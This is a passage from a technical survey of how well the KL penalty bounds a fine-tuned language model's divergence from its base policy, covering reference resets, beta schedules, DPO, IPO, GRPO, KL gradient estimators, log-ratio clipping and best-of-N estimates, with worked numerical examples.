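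It is easier to bound how often the agent visits a particular state and takes a particular action there. If the agent can reach S states, the share of steps that the optimal policy spends on any such state-action pair is at most exp((2S − 1)H/β) times the base policy's share. In the one-state example, the ratio of these shares stays bounded, while the ratio for whole episodes does not. A language agent's state includes everything it has read, so S is far too large for this bound to be useful.

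### Recipes that replace the base policy

All these bounds measure divergence from the reference policy in the KL penalty, which in long training runs is often not the original model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes runs of thousands of steps in which the trained model moves far from its initial reference, and the developers periodically replaced the reference with the latest policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term increasingly dominated the loss as training went on and the updates shrank, so the developers periodically reset the reference to a recent snapshot and restarted the optimizer's state.

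*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) trains a model to reason in a new language by gradually raising the required share of that language. Once the required share is large, it resets the reference and applies the KL penalty. Removing both the reset and the penalty substantially reduced performance. Because of the reset, even an exact optimum would have a guaranteed bound on its divergence only from a partly trained model, not from the base policy.

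A reset can also be implicit. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the methods used for the Kimi models, which fit the log-ratio between the new and the latest policy to the reward minus a baseline. Each update targets a tilt of the latest policy, so it starts a new round.

### Rounds that reach the optimum

Suppose each round ends at its exact optimum and the next round uses that optimum as its base policy. Round i multiplies each probability by exp(r_i/β_i) and rescales, where r_i and β_i are its reward and coefficient. The log-ratios add. If all k rounds use the same r and β, the result is proportional to π0·exp(k·r/β), and

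KL(π_k‖π0) ≤ kR/β.

If the rewards or coefficients differ between rounds, the limit is the sum of R_i/β_i. If they are the same in every round, π_k is also the optimum of a single run with coefficient β/k, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) points out. The sharp bound then applies with β/k in place of β, and the cap log(1/p) holds for any number of rounds, where p is the original model's probability of earning the highest reward.

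Even in this case, the divergences of the separate rounds do not add up to the total divergence from the base policy. The table follows a model that initially passes a checker 1 percent of the time and is then trained in rounds with β = 1.

| Rounds completed | Success rate | KL from the latest round's reference | KL from the original base policy | kR/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 |
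| 2 | 6.9% | 0.025 | 0.077 | 2 |
| 5 | 60.0% | 0.123 | 2.09 | 5 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.003 | 4.56 | 10 |

Over the ten rounds, the divergences from each round's reference policy sum to 0.49 nats. A developer who tracked only this sum would underestimate the total divergence from the base policy by a factor of nine.

If real runs reached their optima, a run with resets would end at the same policy as a run with a single smaller β. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on a task of summarizing Reddit posts, with a larger reward model standing in for human judges. With a 1-billion-parameter model, resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 percent, and no fixed β did as well. But resets made almost no difference with one larger model, and on a different task a 3-billion-parameter model did better with an ordinary KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains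 to resets steering training toward regions where the reward changes less sharply. The summarization result is evidence that runs with the same optimum in theory can end at different policies.

### Rounds that fall short

Even if a round's policy is not optimal, it still satisfies a range bound relative to its own reference, provided it does at least as well as that reference on the round's objective. But KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two rounds with small divergences can together produce a very large one. In this example, R = 1, β = 0.1, and y is a correct answer worded so strangely that the base policy almost never writes it.

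| Output | Reward | Original base policy | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | exp(−400) | 0.5% | 100% |
| Other correct answers | 1 | 1% | 39.5% | 0 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 99% | 60% | 0 |

In round 1, the policy diverges from its reference by 3.1 nats, and J rises from 0.01 to 0.09. In round 2, the reference has a reward of 0.40, and the new policy diverges from it by log 200, or 5.3 nats, which raises J from 0.40 to 0.47. Both divergences are below the range bound of 10 nats. However, the final policy is 400 nats from the original base policy, far more than the 20 nats obtained by adding the two bounds. Its J measured against the original base policy would be −39.

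Round 1 made y possible with only a small KL penalty because its policy writes y only 0.5 percent of the time. The penalty in round 2 then applied only to the increase from 0.5 to 100 percent.

Log-ratios add across rounds, so limits that hold for every output in each round can be summed to limit the total divergence. Huang and colleagues prove such a limit for a simplified version of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with resets. The proof covers policies that train only a linear layer on top of fixed features, with a reward that is linear in the same features. If β equals a bound on the size of the reward, and batch sizes and learning rates are suitable, then with high probability no policy within a round makes any output more than exp(8) times as likely as that round's reference does. The divergence from the original policy after T rounds is then at most 8T nats.

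Their more general theorem allows any kind of policy but asks for great accuracy. Let C be the average over prompts of one over the base model's probability of a best answer. If each of T rounds ends within

1/(64·C·T²·log(eT))

nats of its exact optimum, the final expected reward is within β·log(2C)/T of the highest possible. On most prompts, every policy along the way also gives the best answers at least half as often as the original model. For a model that finds a best answer 1 percent of the time on every prompt, ten rounds would each have to end within about 0.0000005 nats of the optimum. Even this theorem gives no limit on the divergence from the original base policy. A text like y could gain a minute probability in one round and a larger one in the next.

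Huang and colleagues favor resets because a penalty toward a fixed base policy must be weak for the model to come close to the highest reward. They construct a problem in which the base model finds the best answer at least one time in six on average, and train it by exact gradient ascent with a weak penalty of this kind. The expected reward rises, but the probability of the best answer first becomes exponentially small, and training stalls. Strong penalties with frequent resets avoid this problem in their theory, but they increase k in the bound kR/β.

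### Changing β during training

A developer can also keep the original base policy and change β during the run. If the run ends at the exact optimum for the last value of β, the bound is R/β for that value, regardless of the earlier ones. If the run stops before reaching that optimum, the earlier values can matter.

While β is constant and J does not fall, the divergence can grow by at most the rise in expected reward divided by β. Adding this up over the phases of a schedule gives a bound of R/β for the current β, plus

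R·(1/a − 1/b)

for every earlier increase from a value a to a larger value b. A schedule that only lowers β therefore keeps the bound R/β for the current value. Raising β once, from 0.1 to 0.2, leaves the bound at 10 nats for R = 1, the value for the smaller β. But if β goes back and forth between 0.1 and 0.2, each return to 0.2 adds 5 nats. The policy can gain reward while divergence is cheap and give it up again while divergence is expensive, and it then gives back fewer nats than it gained.

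The idealized mirror ascent described earlier avoids this accumulation because its tilt strength always moves toward 1/β for the current β and never passes it. The smallest β used so far therefore bounds the ratio for every output.

Controllers that adjust β automatically may raise and lower it many times. Under the rule that Ziegler and colleagues used, which Lambert gives in *Lecture 10*, each update changes β by a tenth of the relative gap between the measured divergence and the target, up to the 2 percent limit. Doubling β takes at least 35 updates, so the controller responds slowly to a sudden jump. An increase of 2 percent from β = 0.1 adds about 0.2 nats to the bound when R = 1, and a thousand such increases add about 200. After that many increases, the developer has to rely on the measured divergence that drives the controller. An early version of PPO adjusted β more abruptly, doubling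 or halving it to keep the divergence near a target. Lambert reports that developers have since returned to a small constant β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, dropped the KL term.

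## Algorithms that do not optimize the stated objective

The bounds so far all concern the objective J, but many popular training methods that have a coefficient β optimize something else. Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model, group-relative policy optimization rescales the reward during training, and some implementations compute a penalty whose gradient differs from that of the KL divergence. In these methods, β may still limit some quantity, but often not the divergence from the base policy.

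### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked one answer as better. It starts from the formula for the tilted optimum, solved for the reward:

r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β·log Z.

DPO also assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The term β·log Z cancels in the difference. Replacing π* with the policy in training, π, gives a loss for each pair,

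−log σ(β·[log(π(y_w)/π0(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π0(y_l))]),

where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. Minimizing this loss requires neither a reward model nor any samples from π.

DPO replaces the reward with β·log(π/π0), which researchers call the implicit reward. DPO does not clip this quantity, though a developer can clip a reward model's scores. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward can reach 40 for a text with base probability exp(−400), and it goes to minus infinity as π(y) goes to zero. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that it is undefined where the base probability is zero and poorly calibrated where that probability is small.

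The range bound is circular when applied to a policy's implicit reward. Every policy that can produce the same outputs as π0 is the exact tilted optimum, at any β, for the implicit reward β·log(π/π0). The bound limits the divergence to the range of this reward divided by β, so β cancels and only the range of the trained policy's log-ratios is left.

### Outputs outside the data

The DPO loss depends only on differences between the log-ratios of paired outputs in the data set. A policy can therefore reduce the probability of both outputs in a pair by the same factor without changing the loss. The freed probability goes to other outputs.

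Suppose the yes-or-no example with β = 0.5 has a third answer with base probability exp(−400) and a reward between 0 and 1. The tilted optimum says "yes" 88.1 percent of the time and "no" 11.9 percent. Another policy says "yes" 0.881 percent of the time and "no" 0.119 percent, and gives the third answer the other 99 percent of the time. If the data compare only "yes" with "no", both policies have the same DPO loss. The second policy's divergence from the base policy is about 396 nats, while the range bound is 2 nats.

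Proposition 4.1 of Song and colleagues shows that a small error in the implicit reward is enough for such a failure. They assume that the implicit reward, after adding β·log Z, matches the true reward with mean squared error e on outputs of the base policy. Their example has three outputs, and the base policy produces only y1 and y2. The tilted optimum never produces y3 either. Now lower the implicit rewards of y1 and y2 by √e each. This multiplies both of their probabilities by exp(−√e/β), so the policy must produce y3 with the remaining probability,

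1 − exp(−√e/β).

The mean squared error is exactly e, because y3 never occurs under the base policy π0. But the policy can produce y3, so its divergence from π0 is infinite and J is minus infinity. With e = 0.0001 and β = 0.1, y3 makes up 9.5 percent of the policy's outputs. A smaller β makes this share larger.

Language models normally give every text some probability, so an infinite divergence is an idealization. If the base probability of y3 is exp(−400) instead of zero, and the base policy otherwise chooses evenly between a response with reward 1 and one with reward 0, the same policy has a divergence of about 38 nats, which exceeds the range bound of 10 nats at β = 0.1.

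Song and colleagues give another example, which works even when every base probability is positive. Suppose the implicit reward is correct everywhere except on one output, where it is too high by n, and the base policy produces that output with probability 1/n⁴. The mean squared error is 1/n². For n = 100 and β = 0.1, the error is 0.0001, yet the policy almost always produces this output. KL(π‖π0) is 18.4 nats, and KL(π0‖π) is about 980. A reward model with scores clipped to a range of 1 could not make an error of 100, and the range bound (their Lemma 4.1) would apply to the policy that is optimal for its scores.

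### Near-certain preferences

DPO can also lose its regularization on the pairs in the data. Azar and colleagues (2023) studied a family of objectives that maximize the average of Ψ(q) minus β times the KL divergence, where q is the probability that a person prefers the policy's answer to an alternative and Ψ is a nondecreasing function. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), they showed that DPO has the same optimum as the objective with

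Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)),

provided the Bradley–Terry model holds. This function has no upper limit as q approaches 1. If people prefer one answer 99 percent of the time, the implicit rewards of the two answers should differ by 4.6, and at 99.99 percent by 9.2. If the preferred answer wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, and the best policy never gives the rejected answer. This is true at every β.

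Song and colleagues object that the reward must be unbounded if people always prefer one answer to another. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a reward range of 1, people prefer the better answer at most 73 percent of the time. But in a data set with only one comparison per pair, the recorded winner has won 100 percent of the time. A network flexible enough to fit every pair separately can therefore keep lowering the loss by increasing the reward differences without limit. How large the differences become depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β.

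An infinite implicit reward can produce a small divergence. If the base policy gives two answers equal probability and training eliminates one, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. When one answer is always preferred, training has the same effect as letting β go to zero, so the divergence depends on how unlikely that answer was under the base policy. If the earlier 200-token text, with base probability exp(−400), is always preferred to every other text, the divergence is 400 nats.

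Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses Ψ(q) = q. Its optimum, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives it, is

π0(y)·exp(q(y)/β),

rescaled to sum to one, where q(y) is the probability that y beats an answer from a fixed comparison policy. Since q(y) lies between 0 and 1, this optimum satisfies the range bound with R = 1. The loss on a pair is the squared difference between the gap in log-ratios and 1/(2β), so at β = 0.1 the target is a gap of 5 nats even when one answer always wins.

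IPO still does not penalize divergence from the base policy on outputs outside the data. In the three-output example, Song and colleagues show that its loss fixes the ratio of π(y1) to π(y2) but leaves the probability of y3 free. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism of both methods and says that the data almost always provide too few constraints to determine a unique policy.

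Some later methods, such as SimPO and ORPO, do not include the base policy in the loss, so no coefficient in that loss can bound divergence from the base policy.

### When DPO reaches the tilted optimum

The usual defense of DPO is that it has the same optimum as J. If the implicit reward equals the true reward at every output, up to a constant for each prompt, then π is π*, and every bound for the optimum applies. Song and colleagues reply that supervised learning can at best make the error in the implicit reward small on average over the data distribution, as it is in their counterexamples.

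The shortfall is provably at most of order C·√e if no policy that DPO might return makes any output more than C times as likely as π0 does. To cover every possible policy, C must be at least one over the base probability of the least likely text. If that text has base probability exp(−400), C must be at least exp(400), which is far too large for a useful guarantee.

A network's ability to generalize can make DPO behave better than this. In one simulation, Song and colleagues described 100 outputs by 16 features and gave DPO 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. DPO correctly raised the probability of the best output, which was not among those 50. In another simulation, the 500 outputs shared no features, and the comparisons covered only half of them. The average probability of the other half rose during training, although the data contained no information about their rewards.

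*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims a different condition, that DPO and the KL-regularized objective are equivalent if and only if π* gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one for every pair in the data. The tilt multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is their difference in reward, so the condition fails if the base policy favors the rejected answer strongly enough. Suppose the base policy makes the rejected answer 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, Δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The tilt improves the preferred answer's odds by a factor of 148, but π* still makes the rejected answer 6.7 times as likely. A policy can therefore reduce the DPO loss and still give rejected answers a higher probability than preferred ones.

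But the "if and only if" seems too strong. The formula that DPO fits follows from the definition of π* and holds whichever answer π* favors. If the implicit reward were accurate everywhere, DPO would still reach π*, even when π* prefers the rejected answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing J produces the same preference, which they call the optimal trade-off between reward and divergence. Their condition determines whether π* agrees with people about which answer should be more likely. A bound on the divergence depends more on how accurate the implicit reward is outside the data. They also cite Fisch and colleagues (2024), who found that DPO's implicit rewards tend toward infinite magnitude and that even preferred answers can end up with almost no probability.

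### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, has an explicit reward and a penalty for diverging from π0. For each prompt, it samples a group of G outputs from the latest policy, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the optimum, but the division rescales the reward and therefore changes the effect of β.

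With a checker's reward of 1 or 0, and a latest policy that passes with probability p, the standard deviation in a large group is close to √(p(1 − p)). The normalized rewards for passing and failing therefore differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)) instead of 1. Training acts on the original reward as if the coefficient were

β·√(p(1 − p)).

This effective coefficient is at most β/2. It is about a tenth of β when the policy passes 1 percent of the time, and a thousandth of β when it passes once in a million attempts. It is equally small when the policy almost always passes. The same β therefore regularizes the policy much less on very hard or very easy prompts than on prompts it passes half the time.

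Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out what happens over repeated rounds, with an exact KL penalty toward a fixed π0 and no limit on the size of an update. Each round's optimum is a tilt of π0, but its strength depends on the pass rate of the previous round's policy. If the base policy passes with probability p_0 and the policy after round n − 1 passes with probability p, then after round n the odds of passing are

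p_0/(1 − p_0)·exp(1/(β·√(p(1 − p) + s))).

The small constant s prevents division by zero. Mroueh proves that, under mild assumptions, the pass rate converges to a fixed point of this formula that is higher than p_0.

When the base policy passes 1 percent of the time and s = 0.00001, the formula gives these pass rates, with the KL divergence from π0 in parentheses.

| β | Optimum of J | After one round | After many rounds | R/β for the original reward |
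|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2% (0.0002) | 7.0% (0.078) | 3.1% (0.014) | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.6% (0.002) | 60.5% (2.12) | 6.8% (0.075) | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.7% (0.010) | over 99% (4.56) | over 99.9% (4.61) | 1 |

At β = 2, the policy's divergence after one round is four times the bound R/β. Its high pass rate then raises the effective coefficient, and the next round moves the policy back toward π0. The pass rate oscillates before settling at 6.8 percent. At β = 1, the first round brings the pass rate so close to 100 percent that the effective coefficient falls further, and the policy never moves back toward π0. The divergence approaches its upper limit of log(1/p_0), or 4.61 nats.

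The effect is less extreme in smaller groups. In a group of 16, every normalized reward is zero if all the outputs fail, and if only one passes, its normalized reward is √15, or about 3.9. At a pass rate of 1 percent, the normalized rewards of passing and failing outputs differ by 3.7 on average, compared with 10 in a very large group. With β = 1, the first round would end at a pass rate of about 30 percent.

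Dividing by the group's standard deviation also has the advantage of bounding the reward, even if the original reward is heavy-tailed. No reward in a group of G can be more than √(G − 1) standard deviations from the group's mean, so the normalized reward has a range of at most 2√(G − 1). With an exact KL penalty, the optimum of every round then has a divergence of at most 2√(G − 1)/β, which is 194 nats for groups of 16 and β = 0.04. A developer can calculate this bound without knowing anything about the reward model.

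*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in a group of two, the smallest size, the better output gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however much their rewards differ. It also notes that subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would restore the original reward scale.

GRPO uses PPO's clipping rule to limit the ratio between the new policy and the one that generated the current samples. Both analyses omit this rule. It slows each update but doesn't bound the divergence from π0, because the comparison policy changes throughout training.

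### Penalties with the wrong gradient

Even with the correct reward, a program may not enforce the KL penalty. It has to estimate the divergence from sampled outputs, and an estimate that is correct on average can still have the wrong gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that several open-source releases differentiate such an estimate as part of the loss, and that this usually does not give the gradient of the KL divergence.

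The simplest estimate of the KL divergence is the log-ratio of an output y sampled from π, which is correct on average. Automatic differentiation, however, treats the sampled outputs as fixed and returns the gradient of log π(y), which averages to zero under π. In the yes-or-no example, suppose a single parameter z is the log-odds of "yes" and the current probability of "yes" is 0.9. The derivative of log π with respect to z is 0.1 for "yes" and −0.9 for "no", so its average is 0.9·0.1 − 0.1·0.9 = 0. The true gradient of the KL divergence is 0.198, because it includes the effect of z on how often the policy outputs "yes". Differentiated this way, the penalty adds noise to the updates but on average does not pull the policy back, whatever the value of β.

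A program gets the correct gradient if it subtracts β times the log-ratio from the reward and treats the result as a constant when differentiating, as Ziegler's group did. It can also differentiate half the square of the log-ratio. Averaged over fresh samples from π, the gradient of that quantity equals the gradient of the KL divergence, even though the average of the quantity itself is not the KL divergence.

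GRPO uses a third estimate,

π0(y)/π(y) − log(π0(y)/π(y)) − 1,

which is never negative and also averages to KL(π‖π0) when the samples come from π. Vojnovic and Yun show that its gradient essentially belongs to the divergence in the other direction, KL(π0‖π). (They call this the reverse KL divergence, while Song and colleagues use that name for KL(π‖π0).) They say it is unclear whether GRPO's designers intended this.

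For a penalty of β·KL(π0‖π), the comparison with the base policy gives KL(π0‖π) ≤ R/β. It gives no such limit on KL(π‖π0). Setting the gradient to zero gives the optimum

π(y) = β·π0(y)/(c − r(y)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose β = 0.1 and the base policy passes a checker once in a million attempts. With the penalty reversed, the optimum passes 90 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for the optimum of J, and KL(π‖π0) is 12.1 nats, above the range bound of 10. If the base policy passes once in ten billion attempts, the pass rate is still 90 percent and the divergence is 20.4 nats. It grows without limit as successes become rarer, while KL(π0‖π) stays at 2.3 nats. A policy that turns a rare output into a common one pays little under this penalty, because the penalty weights each log-ratio by how often the base policy produces the output.

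We can now combine GRPO's penalty with its normalized reward. In the limit of large groups, if the base policy passes with probability p_0, the gradient is zero when the trained policy's pass rate μ satisfies

μ − p_0 = √(μ(1 − μ))/β.

The solution is at least 1/(1 + β²) for any nonzero p_0. Vojnovic and Yun likewise find that, for questions with two possible answers and large groups, the better answer's probability has a lower limit that depends only on β. The limit is 99.8 percent at β = 0.04, which they give as the default in a widely used training library. They suggest that the reward may largely determine the result at such values.

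With β = 1 and a base pass rate of 1 percent, as in the last row of the table, the solution has a pass rate of 51 percent and a divergence of 1.66 nats. If the base pass rate is instead one in a million, R/β is still 1 and the trained policy still passes half the time, but its divergence is 6.2 nats.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) reports that Shah and colleagues (2025) found that several common KL estimators give biased gradients that can make training less stable. Liu and colleagues (2025) identified a further bias that arises when the samples come from an older policy and the program does not reweight them.

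### Clipped log-ratios

A rare output with a huge log-ratio can make the estimated penalty very noisy. A common remedy is to clip log-ratios to the range [−τ, τ], which limits the penalty on any output to at most β·τ. With β = 0.1, clipping at τ = 10 reduces the penalty for always writing the earlier 200-token text, which has base probability exp(−400), from 40 to 1. A flaw in the reward model that adds slightly more than 1 unit of reward can then make the text worth writing every time.

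A threshold equal to the range bound R/β is not safe, even though no log-ratio at the tilted optimum exceeds it. Suppose R = 1, β = 0.1 and τ = 10, the base policy passes a checker once in a million attempts, and the 200-token text is a correct answer. A policy that writes this text 63 percent of the time and otherwise follows π0 has a clipped objective of 0.037, compared with 0.002 for π*, although its divergence is about 252 nats. On the text, the clipped penalty cancels the reward of 1. Every other output is less likely than under π0, with a log-ratio of about −1, which lowers the average penalty. The average clipped log-ratio is not a divergence and can even be negative.

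A slightly higher clipping threshold τ, above R/β + 1, solves the problem for the exact optimum. Let w = π(y)/π0(y), and let w* be the same ratio for π*. The function w·log w lies on or above its tangent line at w*, which has slope 1 + log w*. Where log w exceeds τ, clipping replaces the function with w·τ, which is still above the tangent line if τ > 1 + log w*. This condition holds for every output because log w* is at most R/β. Clipping very low log-ratios only increases the penalty, so the clipped objective has the same unique maximizer as J, and all the bounds for π* apply.

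Clipping still leaves the divergence of suboptimal policies unbounded. Suppose β = 0.1, τ = 12 and the base pass rate is 1 percent. A policy that writes the 200-token text half the time, and otherwise samples correct answers in the same proportions as π0, has a clipped objective of 0.20, compared with 0.01 for the base policy, but its divergence is about 202 nats. With clipping, a higher objective than the base policy's therefore no longer implies that the divergence is at most R/β.

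Tang and colleagues describe clipping log-ratios as a common way to stabilize training, but their theorems are about how accurately a limited number of sampled outputs can estimate the objective of an already trained policy. They show that clipping changes the objective by at most β times the average amount it cuts from the log-ratios. Sampling more outputs does not reduce this error. Lowering the clipping threshold makes the estimate less noisy but increases the error.

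To balance the two, they recommend a threshold that clips a smaller fraction of the sampled log-ratios as the sample grows. For 1,000 prompts with four outputs each and a confidence level of 95 percent, the rule clips about 14 percent of the log-ratios. That may be sensible for estimating the objective, but a bound on the divergence depends on the outputs whose log-ratios are clipped, so a developer who needs such a bound should also record the log-ratios before clipping.

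## Exact calculations on small and sampled output sets

The range bound R/β is the same for every base policy, so it can be much larger than the divergence of a particular optimum. If there are few possible outputs, a computer can calculate that divergence exactly. For a language model, researchers instead reweight a large pool of sampled responses. Neither calculation involves training a policy.

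### Eight possible outputs

Phan and colleagues pair a fixed base policy that has eight possible outputs with four reward functions, all with values between 0 and 1. The first gives high rewards to outputs that are likely under the base policy, the last gives them to rare outputs, and the other two lie in between. The researchers compute the exact divergences of π* and soft best-of-N, the latter by enumerating every combination of candidates that the sampler could draw.

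In the case illustrated separately, the range bound is 12 nats, at β = 1/12. The bound is the same for all four reward functions, but the optimum's divergence is fairly small when the well-rewarded outputs are common under the base policy and much larger when they are rare.

Suppose the base policy gives eight outputs probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/128, with 1/128 occurring twice, and the rewards are evenly spaced from 1 to 0. The most likely output earns 1 in the aligned case and 0 in the opposed case.

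| R/β | KL(π*‖π0), aligned | KL(π*‖π0), opposed | Sharp bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.123 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 1.67 |
| 12 | 0.43 | 4.02 | 8.52 |

At R/β = 12, the range bound is 28 times the true divergence in the aligned case and three times the true divergence in the opposed case. The divergence in the opposed case is still less than half of the sharp bound. The best output in that case has a base probability of p = 1/128, which caps the divergence at log(1/p) = 4.85 nats.

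At R/β = 1, both divergences are tiny, and it hardly matters where the high rewards are.

### An estimate from the sampler's weights

Enumeration is impossible for a language model, but soft best-of-N already produces numbers from which one can estimate a divergence. Let the weight v_i be the probability with which it picks candidate i from its pool of N. Phan and colleagues study the estimate

D = Σ v_i·log(N·v_i),

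which is the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights. If all candidates have the same reward, D is 0. If one candidate has nearly all the weight, D is close to log N. Four candidates with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.45 nats. The calculation needs only the rewards of the sampled candidates. It doesn't need Z or the probability of any text under any model.

As N grows, D converges to KL(π*‖π0) if that divergence is finite. For a fixed N, the average of D over many pools is at least the divergence of soft best-of-N from the base policy, so a developer can estimate an upper bound on that divergence by sampling. The average exceeds KL(π*‖π0) by less than log 2, or about 0.69 nats, whatever the base policy, the reward and N.

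The proof of both properties starts from the symmetry between the candidates, which makes the average of D equal to the average of A·log A, where A = N·v_1. Since A is positive and averages to 1, we can reweight the distribution of pools by A, which makes pools where candidate 1 has a large weight more common. The average of A·log A is then the KL divergence of the reweighted distribution from the original.

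Under the reweighted distribution, candidate 1 by itself has the same distribution as soft best-of-N's output. Ignoring the other candidates cannot increase a KL divergence, which proves the first property.

For the second property, split the divergence into two parts:

- The average divergence of candidate 1 given the others is at most KL(π*‖π0), by the contraction argument used earlier for soft best-of-N.
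- The divergence of the other N − 1 candidates arises because reweighting favors pools in which candidate 1 has weak competition. Let B be the factor by which reweighting changes the probability of a given set of competitors. This part is the average of log B under the reweighted distribution, which is at most the logarithm of the average of B² under the original one.

Phan and colleagues bound the average of B² by introducing two extra independent candidates. An algebraic inequality splits the expression into two terms, and by symmetry each equals N²·(1/N − 1/(N + 1)). The average of B² is therefore at most 2N/(N + 1), whose logarithm is below log 2.

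The true maximum excess is probably much smaller. Phan and colleagues searched over distributions with two outputs and found an excess of at most 0.084 nats, which occurred when the target almost always produces an output that the base policy produces 8 percent of the time. The largest excess in any of their experiments was about 0.14 nats, for a base policy that mixes three normal distributions, only one of which (with 1 percent of the probability) matches the target. None of a million random pairs of distributions over 256 outputs had a substantially larger excess.

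More often, the average of D is slightly below the optimum's divergence. In one case with a two-peaked target and a single-peaked base policy, the optimum's divergence is 1.994 nats. With N = 64, soft best-of-N has a divergence of 1.895 nats and D averages 1.969.

### How many pools are enough

A single pool gives a noisy value of D, so a developer has to average over several. Phan and colleagues tested this on distributions over 1,000 points, with divergences of up to 12 nats between the target and the base policy. Averaging over 16 pools was enough to give a reliable upper bound on soft best-of-N's divergence, and averaging over 64 gave a result very close to the true average.

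The guarantee is weaker than these experiments suggest. D lies between 0 and C, the bound of Aminian and colleagues for the same N and R/β, so if D averages m, its variance is at most m·(C − m). With N = 1,000 and R/β = 12, C is 6.9 nats, and the standard error of an average over 16 pools could be as large as 0.86 nats.

The error bars in these tests widened as the optimum's divergence rose from 1 to 4 nats, then narrowed again at 12. Phan and colleagues suggest this is because the variance must be small when m is near either end of its range. A narrow spread can therefore mean that D is close to its ceiling, in which case D may be far below KL(π*‖π0).

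They also propose an estimate of the sampler's divergence that approaches the true value from below. To compute it, they draw outputs from soft best-of-N and use fresh pools to estimate how much more likely the sampler makes each one. For the same number of samples, this estimate was much noisier than D.

### A sweep over β with a uniform base policy

Aminian and colleagues compare their bound, log[N/(1 + (N − 1)·exp(−R/β))], with the true divergence of soft best-of-N for a uniform base policy and a maximum reward of 1. They vary β over a wide range for N = 10, 100 and 500 and conclude that the bound is tight at both extremes of β and conservative in between.

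For large β this is true only in absolute terms. The bound and the divergence both go to zero, but the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/β and the divergence in proportion to 1/β². At R/β = 0.1 and N = 100, the bound is 0.099 nats. The quadratic bound for the optimum limits the divergence to at most 0.00125 nats, so the first bound is at least 79 times the divergence.

The claim for small β is wrong. There the sampler becomes ordinary best-of-N and the bound becomes log N. If no two outputs have the same reward and there are many of them, the winner's rank, as a fraction u between 0 and 1, has density N·u^(N−1) instead of 1. Averaging the logarithm of this density gives a divergence of

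log N − 1 + 1/N.

Aminian and colleagues cite this expression as an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-N. The gap therefore stays at or above 1 − 1/N nats no matter how small β becomes. This minimum is 0.9 for N = 10 and almost 1 for N = 500.

The gap can be much larger at intermediate values. If the rewards are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimum's divergence is 1.30 nats. The divergence of soft best-of-N cannot exceed that, but the bound for N = 500 is 6.19 nats. The estimate D does better here, because it never exceeds the bound of Aminian and colleagues in any pool and averages less than 1.30 + 0.69 = 1.99 nats.

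### Pools of 8,192 responses

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, apply the tilt to responses from a real language model. They sampled 8,192 responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for each of 128 prompts. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "gold" reward, which stands in for what people really want. They trained smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of the gold model's pairwise judgments.

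For each small reward model and each β, they weighted every response in the pool in proportion to exp(r/β), then calculated the average gold reward and the divergence of the weights from equal weights. This divergence is D with N = 8,192, computed from one pool per prompt and averaged over prompts.

The main question was how the best achievable gold reward depends on M, the number of judgments. Under tilting, the highest gain across the tested values of β grew roughly like √(log M). This formula explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 48 to 56 percent. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well as its square root.

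Their theory also suggests how much divergence is worth allowing. It models gold rewards as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ and shows that a policy with divergence K gains at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K is the limit that Mroueh proved for sub-Gaussian rewards. The other part says that beyond a divergence of about log(pM), the data can't support any further gain.

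If the trained reward is also normal with standard deviation σ, the optimum's divergence is σ²/(2β²). This equals log(pM) when β = σ/√(2·log(pM)). With p = 0.01, β is 0.38σ for 3,000 judgments and 0.25σ for 300,000, so a hundred times as much data justifies lowering β by only about a third.

Aouad and colleagues do not compare the pool divergences with R/β. They plot reward against optimization effort only for ordinary best-of-N, where they measure effort by log N − 1 + 1/N, which doesn't contain β and reaches 8.0 nats at N = 8,192. For tilting, they report only the peak of each curve.

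### What a pool leaves out

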